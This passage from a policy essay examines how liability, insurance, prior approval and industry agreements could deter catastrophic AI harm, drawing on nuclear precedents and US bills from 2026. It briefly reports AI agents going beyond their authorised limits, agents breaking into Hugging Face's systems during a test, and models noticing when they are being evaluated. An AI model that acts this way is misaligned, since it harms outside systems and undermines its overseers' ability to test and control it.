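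By then, several people who had run Character.AI were working elsewhere. Google licensed its technology and rehired its two founders in 2024, and Disney later hired its former chief executive and several of its engineers. People are entitled to change jobs, but these moves leave those who made the early decisions with little to lose if the company can't pay for the consequences.

### A catastrophe that nobody has funded

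Economists such as Jones have estimated what the risk of an AI catastrophe costs the public, but nobody charges developers for that risk or has set aside money to compensate victims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also admitted that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm, leaving the company with "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

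Those are Anthropic's own losses. Companies selling shares routinely list the risks, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. An investor who finds the list alarming can buy something else, but the list doesn't protect other people.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the harm could exceed what Anthropic could pay. The table values each life at $10 million, as Jones does, and assumes that the company could pay out its entire market value of about $1.66 trillion.

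| Harm | Value of the harm | Most that Anthropic could pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 100% |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 17% |
| 8 billion deaths | $80,000 trillion | 0.002% |

The last two figures are far too generous, because the shares would lose most of their value as soon as such a disaster began.

The stock market can't make up for this. Thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. So will every other investment. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to pay less for the shares when the risk of extinction rises, because selling them would not leave anyone better off after an extinction.

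Nobody could pay for the damage from the worst disasters, so the important figure is how much developers spend on preventing them. Anthropic did not give investors this figure. It has said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. It also admitted that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

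### Whether the public has agreed

Shareholders agree to their risk when they buy shares. For most Americans, the only comparable opportunity to consent has been the midterm elections of November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress.

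This is closer to the kind of election Häggström asked for than anything he could point to in 2025. But the question combined two subjects, so voters would have said yes whether they worried about the electricity bill from a local data centre, worried about extinction, or wanted more AI. No candidate asked voters to approve a particular level of risk, and people in other countries had no vote. The poll shows that Americans care about AI, which makes it harder for developers to treat the public's earlier silence as consent.

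### Why companies sometimes hold back

AI companies give up some gains for safety. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

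Holding back the model may have cost OpenAI revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue at the end of November was no higher than two months earlier, at about $50 billion, and that results for the quarter were nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The model's absence is a plausible reason, but so is competition from Anthropic. OpenAI also kept releasing other models, including a cheaper one in October.

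Legal pressure probably had some influence. Anthropic has disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, demanded information from it, and a group of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But OpenAI chose to pause and to shelve Astra without an order from a court or regulator.

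Reputation and commercial interest explain more. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and few businesses would want to use an agent that might break into someone else's computer. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing. Like the reactor owners in Hausman's study, AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to prevent everyday faults. This incentive offers little protection against a model that behaves well for every customer until it causes a catastrophe.

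Conscience best explains some of the calls to slow down. Both researchers and executives have made them, and Amodei's essay of September 2026 argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On the day Anthropic went public, he promised that it would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its work was safe. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business pressure.

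The filing is more cautiously worded. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. This is consistent with Anthropic sincerely wanting everyone to slow down, and with the models in which every firm would prefer a slower race but none will leave it.

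A long pause by Anthropic alone would be much better evidence of conscience. The seven founders have enough votes to order one even if other shareholders object. At $126 a share, their stakes are worth about $225 billion, so a pause that cut the price by a tenth would cost them about $23 billion.

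## Liability and insurance

Anthropic's seven founders could order a pause at any time, but the public would then depend on their consciences. Lawmakers can instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. Evidence from Texas drillers and New England bankers suggests that people take more care when they have to pay for harm, at least when they can afford to.

### Negligence and strict liability

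Courts can make the owner of the factory with the leaking tank pay for harm under one of two rules, negligence or strict liability. Her old valve leaves a 10% chance of a leak that does 1,000 of harm, and a new one costing 30 would cut that chance to 5%. Suppose first that she can afford any damages. Under negligence, she pays only if she failed to take reasonable care, and a court would probably say that she should have spent 30 to prevent an expected 50 of harm. She expects to pay 100 in damages with the old valve and nothing with the new one, so she buys it. Under strict liability, she pays for the harm even if she took all reasonable care. The new valve cuts her expected damages from 100 to 50, so she still buys it.

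The choice between the two rules can determine whether she runs the factory at all. Suppose it earns 60 before she pays for valves or leaks, and 30 once she has paid for the new valve. Even with that valve, leaks do an expected 50 of harm, so society would be better off without the factory. Under negligence, she keeps the factory open because she has taken enough care to avoid liability, so she earns 30 while the neighbours bear the harm from any leaks. Strict liability would make her pay for that harm, and she would close the factory rather than lose an average of 20.

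Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't judge. Years after an accident, a judge would struggle to say whether a reasonable AI developer would have tested its model for another month. Under strict liability the judge doesn't need to decide, because the developer pays either way. The developer therefore has a reason to test for as long as testing is worth the cost. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents define how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools.

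Negligence can work better than strict liability when the firm can't pay damages in full. Suppose the firm has assets of 400, so it expects to lose 40 with the old valve under either rule. Under negligence, the new valve removes this liability, so the firm spends 30 on it to avoid losing 40. Under strict liability, the new valve only halves the expected loss, so the firm doesn't buy it. The firm's assets must exceed 300 for the valve to be worth buying under negligence, and must be nearly twice that under strict liability. The judgment-proof firm described earlier, with assets of 100, doesn't buy it under either rule.

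### Making the firm buy insurance

Now suppose the law forbids this firm to operate without insurance for the whole 1,000. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is 100 with the old valve and 50 with the new one. The new valve costs 30 and saves 50, so the firm buys it. The firm also has a reason to build the wall that would cut the harm from a leak to 200, because even with the old valve, a wall costing 1 would reduce the premium from 100 to 20.

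But if the insurer can't see the valve, it will assume the worst and charge 100 with or without it. Victims would still receive full compensation, and a factory that couldn't earn enough to pay its premium would close. But the firm would be slightly less careful than it was without insurance, because it would no longer lose even its own 100 in a leak.

The insurer must be able to see the new valve and also work out what it is worth. If fitting it lowered the premium by only 20, the firm would keep the old valve. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and a new technology has few of them.

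The insurer must also be able to pay for the damage. An insurer with only 400 can't lose more than that in a leak, so it can afford to sell the policy for 40, or for 20 to a firm with the new valve. The discount of 20 is again too small to pay for the valve, because the insurer is itself judgment-proof.

When these conditions hold, insurance can even correct overconfidence. The owner who thought the chance of a leak was only 1% refused to buy the valve even though she was fully liable. If her insurer thinks the chance is 10%, it will take 50 off her premium for fitting the valve, and she will fit it whatever she believes about the tank. Cristian Trout (2024) applies this reasoning to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, and that a premium would turn a very uncertain future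 cost into a certain present one.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made nuclear operators buy insurance and capped what they could owe after an accident. Private insurers would not cover the worst accident imaginable, and companies were unwilling to build reactors that might ruin them. At first the government promised to pay a large part of any claims, but Congress later replaced most of that promise with a pool of money from the operators.

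An operator must now carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay up to about $160 million per reactor into a shared pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

The cap is a hidden subsidy, because operators would otherwise have to pay for insurance above $16 billion or risk bankruptcy. Estimates of its value range from less than a million dollars a year per reactor to tens of millions. A wide range is to be expected, since nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. If such an accident would do $100 billion of harm above the cap, full insurance would cost an extra $100,000 a year if the annual chance were one in a million, or $10 million if it were one in ten thousand.

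The charges gave operators little reason to be careful. While the government still provided cover, it charged each plant a fixed fee per unit of maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this fee could have affected only the size of plant an operator chose to build. The pool has a similar weakness, because an operator that causes an accident contributes no more per reactor than one that doesn't.

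Inspections probably did more. A single company, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the operators' liability cover. It sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. The operators also jointly own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute, which the industry created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, inspects its members' plants and passes on what works well elsewhere.

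The Institute has real power over its members. When one utility ignored its warnings, the Institute took the unusual step of showing them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites commentators who found the Institute very effective. He attributes its success to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and the operators' shared dependence on public trust, which an accident at any plant could destroy.

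The effect of insurance alone on the plants' safety is harder to determine, because federal inspectors visited them too and owners already had a commercial reason to prevent faults. Nuclear operators could also help each other with little risk of losing business, since many sold electricity in separate regions. AI companies compete for the same customers and might not want a rival's engineers examining an unreleased model.

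### Cover for research on dangerous germs

In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed charging scientists for the public risks of their research. They were responding to experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which might help people prepare for a pandemic but might also start one. Either an official study would estimate the expected harm, or laboratories would have to buy liability insurance and insurers would estimate it. This price would be added to the cost of the research, so a funding agency could judge the project as it judges any other, by whether the science is worth the money.

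Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The charge for the risk would be $10 million. A funder would pay for the experiment only if it thought the results were worth at least $11 million, and would probably ask first whether the scientists could learn the same thing from a harmless strain. Nobody would have to estimate the benefits separately, which is very hard to do for basic research.

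But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, so a private premium would reflect only the part the insurer could pay. An insurer might also expect to escape payment because investigators often can't prove where a pandemic began. A charge based on an official estimate avoids both problems, as long as the laboratory pays it before starting work.

### When insurers make people more careful

All insurance creates some moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to offset it. They can inspect their customers, charge more for dangerous habits, refuse cover, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Some have done all of this. Others have cut prices to win business, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists and hide information that might help someone sue.

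Trout finds that insurance adds the most where other pressures to prevent harm are weak. A company whose product injures its customers will lose business even without a lawsuit, but one that injures strangers may not. Its managers may also easily ignore the risk if the accident is large and rare. He therefore expects the greatest benefit from insurance against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

For AI, he recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers only a few major developers and only catastrophic harm. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would serve them all. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, because they would then be insuring themselves. With no competitors, the insurer could fund safety research that other insurers would otherwise copy for free, and it could inspect developers strictly without losing customers. He thinks a broad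 requirement with many competing insurers would be worse.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a stake in the subject, although the company did not pay for the research. Developers would own the mutual insurer he prefers, and if they all underestimated the danger, they would set its premiums too low. Outside experts could help set the premiums, but the developers would have a strong incentive to argue with them.

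Such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government requires it. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Some insurers are also reducing their cover for ordinary AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, has offered insurers wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. It is sensible for insurers to exclude risks they can't price, and the exclusions may make a company's lenders nervous. But a developer can still go ahead without insurance, because the law doesn't require any.

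### Strict liability with a cap

Trout's earlier proposal copies the nuclear system more closely. AI developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. They would have to carry insurance up to a cap, so insurers would know the most they could lose. Victims would know whom to sue because nobody else would be liable.

Making the developer pay helps only if the developer is the one who can prevent the harm cheaply, as the coal mines showed. Trout cites research finding that developers usually can do this, and that users have less influence as AI systems act more independently. But some users will be reckless. If a bank gives an AI agent control of its accounts and turns off the alarms, making only the developer liable gives the bank less reason to turn them back on.

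Trout defends the cap by arguing that developers could never pay unlimited damages. He would set it well above what they can pay, but he doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make them more careful and thinks it would only lead them to do less. But Anthropic's cash, investments, credit lines and proceeds from its share sale total about $228 billion, so a $200 billion cap might now protect the company from claims that it could pay.

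Doing less might also be the right result, because a liability rule works if it leads a developer to abandon a project that society should refuse. The cap also weakens the incentive to limit the worst accidents. It would cover only 2% of the harm from a million deaths, and the insurer would pay the same amount if the developer reduced the toll to 100,000.

### Punitive damages for warning signs

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging AI developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to pay for, while they still have money. When an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that suggests a much larger danger, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that danger. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $5 million of damage. If such a failure has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, and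 the developer would owe $105 million in total.

Trout makes four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller harms that reliably signal a catastrophe may be hard to find. Judges and juries would have to estimate that connection case by case, so awards would vary widely. Developers would also find the awards so hard to interpret that they might decide good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

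A developer would also have a new reason to keep quiet about incidents. If admitting its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face had exposed OpenAI to damages many times larger than the harm, the company might have looked less hard for the cause. Courts could reduce this problem by awarding much higher damages for incidents that a company had tried to hide. Weil's method would still not work for a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier, smaller harm for a court to punish.

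### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other AI companies would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the customers of a failed insurer. Friedman hopes that developers would then watch their rivals, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

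Suppose there are ten factories like the one with the tank, each with assets of 100. If any one of them leaks, all ten lose their assets. The owner of any one factory still has no reason to spend 30 on the new valve, which would save her only about 5. But the valve would also save each of the other nine an expected 5, or 45 in all. They would be better off buying it for her if they could agree to share the cost, since none of them would pay 30 alone to save 5.

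Agreement is therefore essential, but American competition law may hinder it. Friedman thinks honest cooperation on safety would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who has introduced his own liability bill, rejects such an exemption because he doesn't want the companies "colluding any further". Companies that agree to test their models for longer could also agree to raise their prices.

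One objection is that companies would take more risks if their rivals paid for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had lost everything, so it would have no less to lose than it does today. He also considers an exception for a company whose survival might help everyone, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. This exception would bail the company out at its rivals' expense, and it would bring back the moral hazard because any large developer could claim to qualify.

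Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These figures are easy to check, but a company can't reduce them by being careful, so the charge would have the same fault as the nuclear fee based on a plant's power output.

Even a whole industry might not be able to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2.9 trillion, or 18% of that cost, and much of this value would disappear during a catastrophe. Google and other large companies could add a lot, though most of their business has little to do with the risk they would be insuring.

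### Charging for extinction in advance

After an extinction, no court would award damages and no insurer would pay them, so a payment can deter such a risk only if the developer makes it beforehand, as with the deposit Tan suggests.

Under Trout's proposal, a government insurer would charge AI developers a fee for each very large training run, the process that produces a new model. In return, the government would cover disasters that private insurers won't. He argues that it already does so in practice, because it can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster. He acknowledges that the cover would be worthless in the case of extinction, but the fee would still work like a tax on the risk.

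The government would have to know how large the risk is, and the people who know most about it work for the developers. Trout therefore proposes surveying many experts, including developers, and rewarding their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts receive a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 20% would say the risk is above 1%, and 30% do, those 30% receive a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so answering honestly usually gives an expert the best chance of a bonus if most of the others are honest too.

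Developers would still want to report low risks, since reporting high ones would raise their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, fining developers that coordinate their answers, and ensuring that most of the experts are independent. These safeguards address dishonesty but can't help if honest experts share the same mistake, and nobody can check the answers against past extinctions.

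A small mistake in estimating the risk could change the fee enormously. Suppose the fee equals the expected harm, and extinction is valued at $80,000 trillion, as before. The fee would be $80 million if the risk were one in a billion, and $80 billion if it were one in a million, which is more than Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue. At a risk of 1%, the fee would be $800 trillion, which nobody could pay, so it would amount to a ban.

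The fee also has to fall when a developer takes more care. Trout suggests tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. Unless the survey also distinguishes between developers, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size.

Trout proposes spending some of the money on safety research that developers choose and help pay for. The government would add more when more developers supported a project. In the standard version of this scheme, if four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. This favors research that many companies could use, which each of them would otherwise leave others to fund.

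### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected AI developers from liability for some of the largest harms. It applied to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety plan and a report on the model, and had followed the plan before releasing the model.

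The bill would have removed liability for negligence in the cases where the most people suffered. If a developer's carelessness led an AI agent to commit a crime that injured 99 people, all of them could sue, but if it injured 100, the developer could escape paying any of them. The bill listed the subjects a safety plan had to cover but did not specify how safe the developer had to be. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

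OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, it said it wanted consistent safety rules across the states, with penalties like those in California and New York for companies that broke them. It hoped the state laws would lead to a national one. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

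The companies have a better argument for limits than consistency. An innovator that keeps only about 2% of the gains but pays for all of the harm will be far too cautious, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Trout similarly defends his cap partly on the grounds that AI may bring large benefits that developers can't charge for. Predictable limits also help insurers offer cover, and without a limit some premiums would be unaffordable.

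This argument supports rewarding developers for the public benefits of their work. It offers much weaker support for a liability shield, which would have protected companies equally regardless of how much their models benefited the public. The shield would also have required no insurance, whereas nuclear operators had to buy insurance and contribute to a pool in return for their liability cap.

The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, without a recorded vote. On July 6 the governor signed a different law, which requires large developers to report on the risks of their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

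### Liability at the federal level

The Trump administration has turned to liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better, Eastland reports. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

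Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on product liability and cybersecurity may be too weak for this. Courts have not settled whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an agent does. This doubt reduces care just as a lack of assets does. If the factory's owner thought she had only a one in four chance of losing in court, she would expect the new valve to save her 12.5 instead of 50, so she wouldn't spend 30 on it, even if she could pay the full damages.

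Several members of Congress have proposed clearer rules:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that users who substantially modified or deliberately misused a system would have the same liability as its developer.
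- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage would also be liable.
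- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would hold developers to a standard that resembles negligence. A company with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for a break-in that happened anyway, so victims would still bear some of the losses. Hawley predicts that companies would pay more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable. The evidence from oil drillers and chemical plants suggests he is right, at least for harms the companies can pay for. The threat of criminal charges might matter more for larger harms. Murphy says that executives would face prison, which can frighten them even when their company has no money left to lose.

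By mid-October Congress had passed no federal law on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing. Some Republicans may support them. But according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the bills will probably be hard to pass, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and he can veto whatever Congress passes.

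## Prior approval, public development and shared gains

Whatever Congress decides about liability, courts award damages only after harm has occurred. The threat of damages does little to restrain a developer that could cause far more damage than it could pay for, or one that doesn't expect an accident. A government can act earlier by deciding which models developers may release, or by changing how they compete or who receives the gains.

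### Approval before release

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A firm usually knows its own risks better than an official does, which favours liability. Regulation is better when the harm would be too large for the firm to pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source.

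Suppose two factories each have an old valve with a 10% chance of leaking, and a new valve costing 30 would cut that chance to 5%. A leak would do 1,000 of harm at the first factory, which is beside a town, and 400 at the second, which is in open country. The new valve would reduce expected harm by 50 at the first and 20 at the second, so only the first should buy it. If both owners can pay for any leak, liability leads to that result. An inspector who can't tell the factories apart has to make one rule for both. She requires the valve everywhere because it saves 70 in total and costs 60, although at the country factory it costs 10 more than it saves. But if each owner has assets of only 100, neither buys the valve under liability, and the inspector's rule works better.

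Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already shown that governments often do best by using liability and regulation together. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because fear of damages leads the most dangerous firms to do more than it requires. But if firms can pay too little of the damages, or victims sue too rarely, no firm exceeds the standard and liability adds nothing. An AI developer can pay for a break-in at another company, so liability is useful there. Protection against a catastrophe has to come almost entirely from the standard, because the developer could not cover the damages.

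Economists have reached different conclusions about how well this combination would work for AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best possible outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers had limited liability. A later version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers developers who are more optimistic than the regulator and whose true beliefs the regulator can't observe. Liability then fails because optimists expect to pay little. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for optimists, so they would pretend to be worried. Under the best policy in this version, the regulator first decides whether a system needs a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws it according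 to the results.

The two versions don't entirely conflict. In the earlier one, developers also chose how novel to make their systems, and liability discouraged excessive novelty, as Rebelo explained in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024). In the later version, the developer has already designed its system, so the model leaves out most of this benefit of liability.

A regulator might have to insist on a trial if a developer underestimates the risk of its system. Suppose a system will bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 1,000 if it isn't, and the regulator correctly puts the chance of harm at 20%. Releasing it immediately would cause an average loss to society of 120. A trial on 1% of users would reveal whether it was safe while doing only 1% of any harm. Society would then have an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 10, for an average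 gain of 78. Even if the delay reduces that gain by 20, the trial is worthwhile. Suppose also that the developer would receive the whole gain and pay for all the harm, but puts the chance of harm at 1%. It expects to gain 89 from an immediate release and about 79 from a trial, after allowing for the delay, so it will skip the trial unless the regulator requires one.

This works only if the trial is much safer than the release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to the number of users, which is reasonable for fraud or misinformation. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a system that could escape its developer's control might do all of its harm before it had any users. For releases that nobody can reverse, the regulator should, under the model, allow those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The regulator then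 has to rely on its own estimate of the risk, which the trial was supposed to improve.

### Bills that would let Washington stop a model

Some American states already require developers to disclose risks, as the Illinois law of July 2026 does. Disclosure helps outsiders notice a danger but doesn't stop a release, and a company may describe its safety work too favorably. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Technology groups object that different rules in each state create too much work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

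Federal proposals go further, and the closest to a true licence is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until they had put it through a federal testing programme, and they would have to hand over code and other technical materials on request. Training compute is easy to measure, but better software can make a model below the limit just as dangerous, and changing the limit would need a vote in Congress.

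Most of the newer proposals let developers release a model unless the government stops them, rather than requiring a licence first. The difference matters most when officials are overworked or unsure, because their delay holds up useful models under a licence system but lets dangerous ones through under a system of stop orders.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would require independent audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

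Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe releases. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

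The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November, he still hoped that both parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

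Anthropic has also privately offered lawmakers a draft. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Many Democrats oppose the draft's override of some state laws, including rules on outside audits. The draft follows a framework that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual AI research budget is above $1 billion.

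Anthropic says the bill would let the government block or deter dangerous releases. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports further criticisms that the threshold is high and that Anthropic would be writing rules for itself. Anthropic also has a particular reason to want a judge involved, because in June 2026 the government used export controls to make it suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

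The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the figure of 50 people. News reports of the draft give a size of harm but no probability. Suppose a model would bring gains worth $100 billion. The public should refuse it, under the formula for society's risk threshold, if the chance of a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, is above about 1%. For eight billion deaths, the limit is about one in 800,000. A judge might not call either risk imminent. A better rule would require less certainty as the possible harm grew.

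The draft would give evaluators that found an imminent risk 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. It would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract would still have a reason to please the developer. The government could remove that reason by choosing the evaluator itself and billing the developer.

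Other proposals are at the extremes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophes, which would be too late to prevent the worst of them. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

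### Agreements between rivals

A national law can't stop a foreign developer, and even domestic rivals can race until they need permission. Some proposals therefore try to change how developers compete.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer's promise to be careful should lead its rivals to slow down rather than speed up, provided the promise is convincing, and every firm can end up better off. One likely reason is that a firm that expects a slower race has less need to sacrifice safety to keep up. Anthropic appears willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does, which is not a commitment of this kind. A promise would be more convincing if the company put down a deposit that it would lose by breaking its word.

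Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that help rivals cooperate on safety:

- they trust each other;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates loses little if another cheats;
- a cheat gains little;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The possibility of a catastrophe meets only the last condition. Frequent inspections can help meet three of the others, because companies trust what they can check and will notice cheating before the cheater gets far ahead.

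In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan finds that inspections slow the race to AGI during development but make it unstable in the final stage. If inspectors come every three months, a developer two years from AGI gains little by cheating between visits, but one that is two months away could finish before the next visit.

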